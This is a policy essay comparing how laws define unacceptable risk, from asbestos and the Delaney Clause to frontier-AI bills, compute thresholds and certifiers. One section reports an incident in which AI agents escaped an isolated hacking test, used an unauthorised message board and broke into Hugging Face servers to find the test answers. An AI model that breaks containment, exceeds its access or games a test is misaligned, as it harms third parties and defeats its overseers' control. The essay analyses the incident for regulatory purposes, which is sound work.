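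### "Unreasonable" chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", using the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. The act did not define "unreasonable". It left open how to weigh lives against costs and how many milder measures EPA had to rule out before it could ban a chemical.

In 1989, after ten years of preparation, EPA banned nearly all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The judges found that EPA had not properly considered less burdensome options or the dangers of substitutes.

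The judges also examined the costs product by product. Banning asbestos pipe would have cost at least $128 million to save about three lives, or more than $40 million for each. They remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The court judged parts of the ban unreasonable although EPA had judged it reasonable as a whole, and the word "unreasonable" did not determine which approach was right.

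EPA did not complete another ban under this provision until after Congress rewrote it in 2016. The agency must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and weigh costs only when it chooses how to respond. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and added deadlines. In 2024, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, the last type still imported. The law still sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" risk, so the reform worked mostly by separating the judgment of risk from the choice of response, which the old law had combined. The FRONTIER Act would combine them again for AI, because its test of acceptable risk includes a model's benefits.

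### "Undue dampness" in New Zealand

In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed local building rules with a national code that described the results buildings had to achieve. Roofs and outside walls had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. The code did not specify how much dampness was undue, or what tests a new type of wall had to pass. The government published some approved designs, but builders could use others if a local council or a private certifier accepted them.

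Builders put up thousands of houses with little or no roof overhang and smooth, plaster-like cladding, often fixed straight onto the frame. Water that got in could not drain or dry out. Changes to the timber rules in the 1990s also let builders use untreated frames, many of which rotted. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected and that repairs and related costs would total NZ$11.3 billion.

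Manufacturers and builders filled the gap in the wording with their own claims about what would keep water out. Councils and certifiers often accepted these claims, and private certifiers depended on builders for business. Poor workmanship, untreated timber and weak national oversight also contributed to the failures. But a required test might have exposed the faulty walls before builders used them on thousands of homes.

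The government kept the broad goal and added a method for meeting it. Under guidance issued in the mid-2000s, designers score a house's walls on factors such as wind exposure, height and roof overhang, and walls with higher scores need a drained cavity behind the cladding. California's SB 53 leaves AI developers in much the same position as the cladding manufacturers, since each developer writes its own account of how it will control a "foreseeable and material" risk.

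### The Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit common pollutants to levels "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. This standard is at least as broad as "unreasonable risk", and it is harder to apply than it looks. Scientists have found no level of fine particles below which nobody is harmed, so any limit above zero allows some deaths.

In 1999 a federal appeals court held that EPA had no clear principle for choosing one air pollution limit over another. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The Court read "requisite" in the Clean Air Act as sufficient but not more than necessary, and held that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when setting these limits. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court had never required a statute to specify "how much" of a harm "is too much".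 He added that Congress must give more guidance when it grants an agency broader powers.

The act makes up for its broad wording with a procedure. EPA must review each limit every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee that includes a physician and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. If EPA proposes to depart from that advice, it must explain why. Each limit specifies what to measure, over what period, how to combine the readings, and what level is too high. The main limit for fine particles applies to the yearly average, averaged over three years. EPA set it at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, then lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024, without a change to the act's wording.

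The schedule is weaker in practice. The first three reviews of the fine particle limits took nine, six and eight years, and environmental groups and states often had to sue to get decisions. The procedure also did not keep politics out of setting the limit. In 2025 the Trump administration asked a court to throw out the limit of 9. But the limit was published, and outsiders could use the scientific record to defend it.

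AI would be harder to fit into this five-year cycle. Air monitors produce readings every day and researchers can compare death rates between cities, whereas an AI agency would collect plenty of evidence about what models can do but hopefully very little about disasters. Its reviews could therefore update capability thresholds and risk models much more confidently than the tolerated probability of a disaster. Five years would also be far too long, since several generations of models would be released between reviews.

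### What American courts now allow

A broadly worded AI law would raise two legal questions: whether Congress may let an agency decide which risks are unacceptable, and who decides what the law's words mean.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935. Justice William Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote in the benzene case, wanted to strike down the provision at issue there because he thought Congress had left the hardest choice to OSHA. Most of his colleagues have not followed him. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted six to three to uphold a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. The challengers wanted a numerical cap on what the regulator could raise. The majority held that the instruction to raise "sufficient" money gave enough guidance,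 since it ruled out raising too much as well as too little.

Congress therefore probably doesn't have to put a probability in an AI law. But it would be wise to name the harms and the law's purpose, because a power to block any frontier model would be far broader than most. A separate line of cases, including *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), also requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. A regulator that relied on an old, general statute to halt a major release would have a weak legal basis.

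*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) matters more for how a definition works in practice. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves. If a law banned "severe" AI risks without defining "severe", a judge could decide whether an attack that killed 40 people qualified, and would not have to follow the agency's view.

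Congress can avoid much of this by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term, or by using words such as "reasonable" that leave the agency some discretion. *Loper Bright* allows both. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and explained its decision. A phrase like "severe risk, as the Secretary defines it by regulation" would therefore be much safer than "severe risk" alone, even though the two are equally vague when Congress passes them.

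The law scholar John Meisel argues that the *Loper Bright* decision pushes Congress to write more precise laws by penalising vague ones. *Loper Bright's Penalty-Default Rule*, a response from the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, finds his predictions largely persuasive but still untested. The pressure may be weak, because the legislators who save time with a vague phrase may have left office by the time a court interprets it.

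These doctrines apply mainly to binding rules. A president could immediately adopt a vague definition for voluntary testing, and there would be little to challenge in court or to enforce.

### "Severe" AI risks

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law would require companies to evaluate their models for "severe risks" and explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". The blueprint lists the fields to examine: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and progress towards AI that improves itself. It does not define how bad or how likely a harm in these fields must be to count as severe.

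Fatima Faisal Khan's critique for the Institute for Security and Technology identifies provisions in the blueprint that depend on vague terms for risk and harm. An employee who reports a "severe risk" would be protected from retaliation, but a court would first have to decide whether the risk was severe. The blueprint would base liability on "severe harms", whereas most liability law bases it on how carefully the company behaved. The new law would also override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase Khan expects to cause years of lawsuits unless Congress defines it.

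Congress could partly answer this criticism by borrowing the minimum for casualties and damage shared by the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which OpenAI proposes to build on. It could not borrow a tolerated probability, because those laws don't set one. The minimum would also be hard to apply to self-improving AI, which might lead to harm but is not itself a harm.

If Congress left the gap, the testing centre CAISI would probably fill it, with a lot of help from the companies it tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure self-improvement, using data the developers supply. Khan warns that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by industry is "in effect, an industry regime". She accepts that the companies have expertise the government needs, and suggests that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

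Vagueness could be a bigger problem if Congress overrides state law before the evaluation methods are ready. Congress can override state law in a day, but the methods may take years, and in the meantime the states' definitions would no longer apply and the federal one would not yet work. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release anyway, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

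### "Acceptable" risks in Europe

The EU AI Act has a similar gap in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a place at school. These rules are separate from the Act's systemic-risk duties for frontier models. A provider must reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify to whom it must be acceptable or at what cost.

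*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) criticised the European Commission's original requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible". This wording sets no stopping point, even though it sounds strict, because a provider can always add another safeguard.

European law had already used the same phrase for medical devices, and around 2010 the Commission insisted that it left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a product was safe enough to sell. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof of compliance, and that term seems to mean little more than current good practice in the industry. A standard too strict to meet had become vague, and companies made the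 real trade-offs between safety and cost privately.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, under which risks would be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" after weighing the burden of further safeguards. They argued that a company which has to justify its reasoning openly is more trustworthy than one that pretends costs don't matter. They also wanted detailed guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. The final Act is a compromise that requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and covers only risks they can reasonably mitigate through design or technical information. It does not define "acceptable", and providers and the European standards bodies will do most of the interpreting.

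Reasonableness is still worth recommending, despite what "unreasonable risk" did to the asbestos ban, because the burden of proof can be assigned differently. EPA had to show that asbestos was unreasonably dangerous, while a European AI provider has to show that its system is acceptably safe. When the evidence is thin, as it is for most frontier AI risks, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. The choice between "severe", "unreasonable" and "acceptable" probably matters less than a clause stating which side must prove its case and how much doubt is allowed.

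### Leaving room to learn

The best defence of a vague definition is that nobody yet knows enough to write a precise one. A numerical threshold chosen now might rest on a poor risk model, and changing it later would mean reopening the political argument. Soon after its creation, OSHA turned thousands of voluntary industry guidelines into binding rules and then had to deal with the ones that made no sense. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it calls for institutions that can experiment and update their standards. Khan replies that an "adaptive" institution also has discretion, which leaves it open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. She would let it change binding rules only after public comment and with published reasons.

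A vague definition also doesn't, by itself, help people learn how to apply it. Diver describes how American immigration officials decided which temporary visitors could become permanent residents. In 1981 the immigration service withdrew a draft list of factors to consider, saying it could not foresee every factor that might matter. But it published only about 100 of its thousands of decisions each year, so applicants and junior officials had little to learn from. One study found that the service eventually reversed more than 90% of the initial refusals that people appealed. Federal AI testing has the same weakness as long as its main benchmark is classified and most of its verdicts on American models are unpublished.

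A law could start with broad terms and require an agency to make them more precise later. Congress might name the harms, give an agency two years to publish a tolerated probability for each, and require a public explanation of every decision in the meantime, with sensitive details removed. Since agencies often miss deadlines, the law would also need a provisional figure that takes effect automatically if the agency publishes nothing. It should be strict enough that developers would rather help the agency finish its work than wait.

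## When is a definition too rigid?

A definition is too rigid when the officials applying it can see that it gives the wrong answer but cannot correct it. The classic American example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer, at any dose. The computing-power thresholds in AI laws have a similar weakness, since they date from a time when bigger training runs were the main way to make a model more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Several definitions of dangerous AI would not have covered the breach because it happened during a test, involved an unreleased model or killed nobody.

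### The Delaney Clause

In the 1950s, the FDA allowed traces of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney said this had opened a door to carcinogens, and that the door "should be slammed shut and locked" (quoted in *Les v. Reilly*, 9th Cir. 1992). Scientists told Congress they could not determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, so a total ban looked like the only safe choice.

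Officials still had to judge whether an appropriate test showed that a substance caused cancer in people or animals. If it did, they had to refuse the substance, however small the risk or large the benefit. Congress added similar clauses for colour additives in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968.

The clause came to cover more substances as science improved. In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), an industry group pointed out that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958, but by 1978 knew of 37, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Chemists also learned to detect smaller traces. The clause has an exception that allows a carcinogenic drug for livestock if an approved method finds no residue in the meat. The Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995) concluded that FDA could not call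 a detected trace "no residue", even if it was too small to pose a significant risk. A more sensitive instrument could therefore end a drug's exemption even though the drug was no more dangerous than before.

In 1986 the FDA tried to create an exception for trivial risks by approving two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals. It did so because a scientific panel put the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for one dye and 1 in 9 million for the other. At those maximum rates, if all of the roughly 240 million Americans had used both dyes for life, the first would have had about a 1 in 80 chance of causing one case of cancer, and the second would have caused about 27 cases.

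The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled "with some reluctance" that the clause had no such exception. The judges noted that the ban could make people less safe. Because only carcinogens faced an absolute ban, a manufacturer that had to give up a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer could switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of some other harm.

EPA lost a similar case over four pesticides. The law allowed carcinogenic residues in processed food only up to the limit for the raw crop, so a pesticide that became more concentrated when grapes dried into raisins could fall under the ban, while a more dangerous one that did not concentrate could stay in use. EPA wanted to keep allowing pesticides that concentrated if the risk was negligible, which GAO said generally meant a lifetime risk of no more than 1 in a million. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit refused to allow this,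 although EPA cited research suggesting that concentration was a poor indicator of actual risk.

The Supreme Court let the decision stand. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that, according to EPA officials, at least 32 pesticides might face bans. The effects could also have spread to fresh food, because EPA's policy was to stop allowing a pesticide's residue on a raw crop if it could not approve the residue in processed food.

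Congress changed the rule for pesticides in 1996, with a House vote of 417 to 0. The new standard is "reasonable certainty of no harm", which a congressional committee interpreted in its report on the bill as no more than one cancer per million lifetimes. It covers both raw and processed food and adds a tenfold safety margin for children. The bans on carcinogenic food additives and colours stayed in force.

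In January 2025, the FDA revoked its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed drugs "as a matter of law", after advocacy groups petitioned it in 2022 (FDA, 2025). According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025), the agency found no risk to human health. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug manufacturers have another year.

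### The case for a bright line

Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, defends the Delaney clause by separating the question of how much cancer risk to accept from the question of who decides. Even someone who finds zero risk too strict a standard might want elected legislators to decide, because the FDA had used its discretion to allow Aramite in food. One advocacy group called the clause "a concrete tool for citizens".

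This is also the best reason to think that a bright line resists lobbying. A company has little to gain from lobbying an official who cannot grant an exception. It can still dispute the test results, as the makers of the two dyes did, or ask Congress to change the law, which is harder to do quietly. The petitioners against Red No. 3 only had to show FDA that the dye caused cancer in animals, not that it endangered people.

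But officials still have to enforce a bright-line rule. The FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 but allowed it in food for another 35 years. Officials who think a rule is absurd may also reinterpret its words. The FDA once argued that a dye could cause tumours in laboratory animals without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense, but the D.C. Circuit rejected this reading.

A strict ban also does less harm when the banned product is easy to replace. The judges thought Congress might have accepted a rigid rule for dyes because it saw little value in them. Few people would say that about frontier AI. A rule against any detectable uplift for would-be poisoners would repeat the mistake of the Delaney Clause, because larger studies can detect smaller effects, and eventually almost any useful model would fail. Raman and colleagues' threshold for weapons has this problem because it treats any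 detectable uplift as "substantial".

### Counting computing power

The main fixed numbers in AI law are training compute thresholds: 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act, and 10²⁶ in both California's SB 53 and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Although these thresholds determine which models the rules cover, not which products are unacceptable, as Delaney did, in both cases lawmakers tied a lasting concern to a measurement whose meaning changed.

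Compute was a reasonable choice at first. More compute had reliably produced more capable models, only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, and developers could estimate how much compute a run would use before starting it. Using compute also didn't require agreement on how to measure danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that no research singled out 10²⁶ operations as a dangerous level. Supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that also used that threshold, mostly saw it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

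Efficiency gains weaken the proxy. If, for example, better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below even the EU threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push many ordinary models past the trigger. The trigger would then miss some dangerous models and cover a growing number of harmless ones.

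Computing power spent after training is a bigger problem. In September 2024, about two weeks before the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and its accuracy improved with more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations. A training threshold doesn't account for how long users let a model think or how many copies they run.

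Regulators also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data. If a developer trains a small model using a better design that a large model discovered, much of the small model's ability may come from computing that nobody counted. SB 53 settles part of this by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. States could settle the rest differently, so a model might count as frontier in one state but not in another.

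One alternative is a capability trigger, which Executive Order 14409 uses for hacking abilities. It is closer to the danger, but no one knows whether the rules apply until someone tests the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. The problem is worst during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure.

They would rather regulate the developer. Their sample wording would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Regulating the company also covers risks that don't come from any single model, such as a stolen algorithm, a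 saboteur on the staff, or two models that are dangerous only in combination.

A spending threshold could miss a small company, for instance one that modifies a powerful model that anyone can download. It also goes out of date, though probably more slowly than a compute threshold.

Existing texts mix the two approaches. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's triggers include revenue and AI spending. None of these triggers defines which harms are unacceptable, but a company-based trigger has a clear advantage for models that a developer never plans to release.

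### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during an internal test of hacking ability. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data, an incident the company called a "warning shot". A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Most of the agents used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, and they pooled their work across tests that should have been separate. A training-compute threshold would not measure either the reasoning effort or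 the pooling.

The table applies the existing definitions to the breach. Some of the answers are debatable, because no court or agency has ruled on them.

| Text | Would it cover the breach? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State laws' definition of catastrophic risk | Not as a disaster | No deaths, and no reported damage near $1 billion |
| SB 53's incident reporting | Unclear | Loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone, but some deception of the developer also counts |
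| EU AI Act | Doubtful for the research model | The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research before they reach the market |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | The voluntary review comes before a release, and OpenAI planned none |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Yes, as an incident | A system acted against its instructions, though the bill's main penalty concerns deployment |
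| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Apparently not | It excludes structured testing |

The state laws define a risk, not just an event, so a developer could still have to treat a breach like this as evidence in its next assessment. The gap is clearer in the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same casualty and damage figures. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment wording because of the breach.

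The most awkward case is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), because its sponsors cited the breach as a reason to pass it. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Its definition of an incident is fairly broad. One category requires at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but the others, such as hiding from monitoring or pursuing a goal the developer did not intend, require no harm. However, an event in any category counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical breach would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers.

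A lawyer could argue the opposite. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to complete their test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still listed the question as open in late November. The bill also covers only companies that offer their technology to others. OpenAI does, but it never offered the research model, so whether the bill covers OpenAI in this case is also open to dispute.

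Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The drafters therefore did not write the exclusion to spare OpenAI, though it was still in the bill when Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July.

A definition needs some exclusion for testing. Testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding their abilities, and if every successful attempt counted as an incident, developers would have a reason to test less. The exclusion should apply only while the effects stay inside the test environment. SB 53's exclusion is narrower. When a model deceives its developer, the law exempts this only in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

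An AI law could keep mass casualties as the harm to prevent and also list warning events, such as an escape from a test environment, that developers must report whatever the damage. Nuclear regulators similarly track core damage separately from deaths, because a meltdown that hurts nobody still shows that the safeguards failed. Lowering the casualty figure in the definition of unacceptable harm until a breach like this counted would be a mistake. Mandatory reporting of warning events might have helped in July. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

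### Fixed harms and adjustable tests

The most promising remedy is to put a stable statement of harm in the statute and let agencies revise the thresholds and tests. The Delaney Clause fixed the harm (cancer), the tolerated risk (none) and the kind of evidence (a positive test in people or animals) in a single sentence, so officials could not update any of them without breaking the law. The 1996 pesticide law separated them. The statute requires a reasonable certainty of no harm, the committee report gives a figure of one in a million, and EPA sets the limit for each pesticide.

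For AI, Congress could name the harms and the probability it would tolerate. An agency would set capability thresholds by regulation, and testers could replace an outdated test without approval from Congress or the agency. Compute thresholds belong in regulations too. The EU has partly done this by letting the Commission amend its compute threshold without new legislation.

This structure has a good record. NIST has kept the same three security levels for government computers since 2004 while revising the controls beneath them, and EPA lowered its radiation dose limit without changing the cancer risk it tolerated. The drawback is that important decisions move to a level that fewer people watch. The Energy Department, for example, raised its plutonium threshold more than fourfold without changing the public definition. An AI agency should therefore have to publish its reasons whenever it changes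 a threshold.

Congress also has to choose carefully what agencies may adjust. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, but it could not update the definition of an incident, which the breach showed to be faulty.

### Review dates and emergency powers

Delaney's supporters expected someone to revisit the clause. In 1960 Arthur Flemming, the secretary responsible for FDA, promised to ask Congress for more discretion once scientists could establish safe doses. But the law set no date for a review. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit wrote that the time for Congress to act "may well have arrived", and the ban on carcinogenic colours is still in force 39 years later.

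A fixed review date makes that kind of neglect harder. The best-known example is in air pollution law, though EPA has often missed its deadlines. Each review also takes staff time and gives companies another chance to lobby, so different parts of a definition should have different schedules. Tests might need revision every few months and capability thresholds every year, while the tolerated probability could stay the same for much longer. A serious incident should also trigger an unscheduled review.

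Emergency powers cover dangers that no review anticipated. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could order measures in proportion to the incident, from suspending certain accounts to a full shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to comply in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it $20 million a day. It could also go to court. But the department must first determine that a covered incident has occurred, so it could not use these powers against a danger that the definition leaves out.

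Aviation regulators have used such powers for decades. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash, well before investigators had finished their work, although many other countries acted sooner. The record for AI is shorter and less encouraging. The export control order that led to the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 formally barred only foreign nationals. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until 1 July. The order used a power written for another purpose, and its effect was much wider than its terms required. An emergency order for AI should at least have to name the danger, use the mildest measure likely to work, and expire unless the government renews it.

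### Safety cases

With a safety case, the regulator sets the level of risk and the developer chooses the evidence that its system meets it, so there is no fixed test. This suits a technology whose tests go out of date quickly. It could also cover internal testing, which most of the definitions in the table handle badly. Before running a hacking test, a developer would have to explain why the model could not get out of the test environment, and a reviewer could question each assumption.

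Britain has long used safety cases, and some have failed badly. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required operators to submit a safety case for each offshore installation. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the dangers that destroyed it.

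The same thing could easily happen with AI, where developers are under pressure to release and few outsiders understand the systems well enough to challenge them. Two developers could also present such different evidence that nobody could compare their models, which would defeat much of the purpose of a national definition. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring a few common tests in every safety case, setting the tolerated risk itself, and paying independent experts to look for flaws in the developer's argument.

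## Who should write the definition, and should there be only one?

Most of the federal proposals would have someone outside the AI companies check whether a frontier model is safe. They differ on who should decide how much risk is too much, and several leave that decision to whoever does the checking. A single government author makes the most sense for the value judgment of which harms the country refuses to risk and at what probability. The case for several authors is stronger for test methods and for harms that arise in only one industry.

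### The case for a government definition

A company isn't entitled to decide how much danger other people should bear, even though it may know better than anyone how its model behaves. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and allies ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards.

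Some company leaders also seem willing to accept very large risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to the Associated Press. His figure covers AI as a whole and not any one model, but no nuclear or aviation regulator has accepted a risk close to that. Someone with that view might still build frontier models, for example because they expect a less careful competitor to build them otherwise, but the public never agreed to take the risk.

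A company can also change its own limit. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first announce the change and decide for itself that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

ARI's August blueprint would take this power away. Developers would advise on the minimum federal standards, but a regulator would write them and update them on a fixed cycle. The regulator could add new kinds of risk but could not remove the five in the statute or accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. Government examiners would assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might eventually help with the first assessment, but never with the second.

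The rule against lowering the margin of safety would stop a regulator from quietly giving in to industry. It could also lock in mistakes, as a similar rule did with some of EPA's drinking water limits for radioactive substances. ARI would allow looser technical requirements where better safety methods keep the public equally safe, but this helps only if someone can measure the margin of safety.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, would require every frontier model to pass a review before release. Sexton complains that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft before it requires anyone to consider whether to block a model before its release. CAISI or a licensed private firm could do the review, but either way CAISI would need at least $100 million a year. Sexton puts its current budget at $15 million, compared with the Associated Press' figure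 of $10 million.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November proposal for a common hazard scale, would have several agencies write the definition. The agencies' scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and they would check it against real incidents. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, much as bank examiners work inside banks, with full access to facilities and models. The examiners would deal only with national security, so they would have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

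Six months is very little time for several agencies to write a shared scale. NIST took more than a year to write the three-level scale for government computers, even with a clear legal mandate and no co-authors. The proposal includes no lead agency and no process for settling disputes, and EPA and the NRC spent years failing to agree on a much narrower question. A rough scale in six months might still be useful if the agencies treated it as a first version.

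A sceptic can object to all three proposals that a government might not define unacceptable risk even if it were given the job. ARI's regulator would decide what is "adequate", Third Way's reviewer would catch "unacceptably high risks" and the hazard scale would match safeguards to levels of danger. None of the proposals sets a tolerated probability, so an official's unwritten tolerance would replace a company's. That would still be some improvement, because voters can remove the people who appoint the official.

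### States as laboratories

The traditional American argument for several definitions is that states can try different rules and copy whatever works. States do differ in their approach to frontier AI. Tam explains in *United States* that Connecticut's law is narrower than Illinois's and focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. States may also act sooner than Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and that many candidates had promised to address technology issues such as data centres.

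So far, however, states have experimented with procedures but not with risk tolerance, since California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. It would be hard to learn much from different tolerances anyway. If one state accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 100,000, probably neither would see a disaster for thousands of years. A disaster caused by a model released under the laxer rule could also happen in the stricter state.

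In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it overrides state law, because a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The burden is probably small while three states share a template, but it would grow quickly if the newly elected state governments wrote their own definitions.

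### Private certifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the law scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a market for regulation. The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators. Each AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the outcome. The government can take away a regulator's licence if it fails to achieve the outcome. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, while companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public.

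Their proposal therefore needs a national definition, because competing certifiers must all aim at the same outcome. Without one, a developer could choose the certifier that accepts the most risk.

Regulatory markets also work better for common harms than for rare ones. If the government sets a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, it can count the crashes and find out within a year or two which private regulators are doing a bad job. But suppose it tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of disaster from a frontier model, and a careless private regulator approves a model with a risk of 1 in 1,000. That model is ten times too dangerous, but the government would wait 1,000 years on average for a disaster to show it. The government would have to judge private regulators by their methods instead, which takes the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to supply.

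Dean Ball, a policy writer who briefly advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version in a 2025 paper on the private governance of frontier AI. Developers could choose to be certified by a private body overseen by the government, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. ARI rejects this bargain. Under its blueprint, passing an examination would never protect a developer from liability, and certifiers whose work the government relied on would be liable for their own negligence.

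Ball's support for competition does not extend to the states. His draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), proposed a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. He wanted courts to develop the common law on AI during that period, an approach that would suit harms from defective chatbots much better than it would suit pandemics.

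Certifiers paid by the companies they judge have an incentive to be lenient. New Zealand's private building certifiers had this incentive, as did the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Sexton warns that private verifiers could become rubber stamps. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of AI developers.

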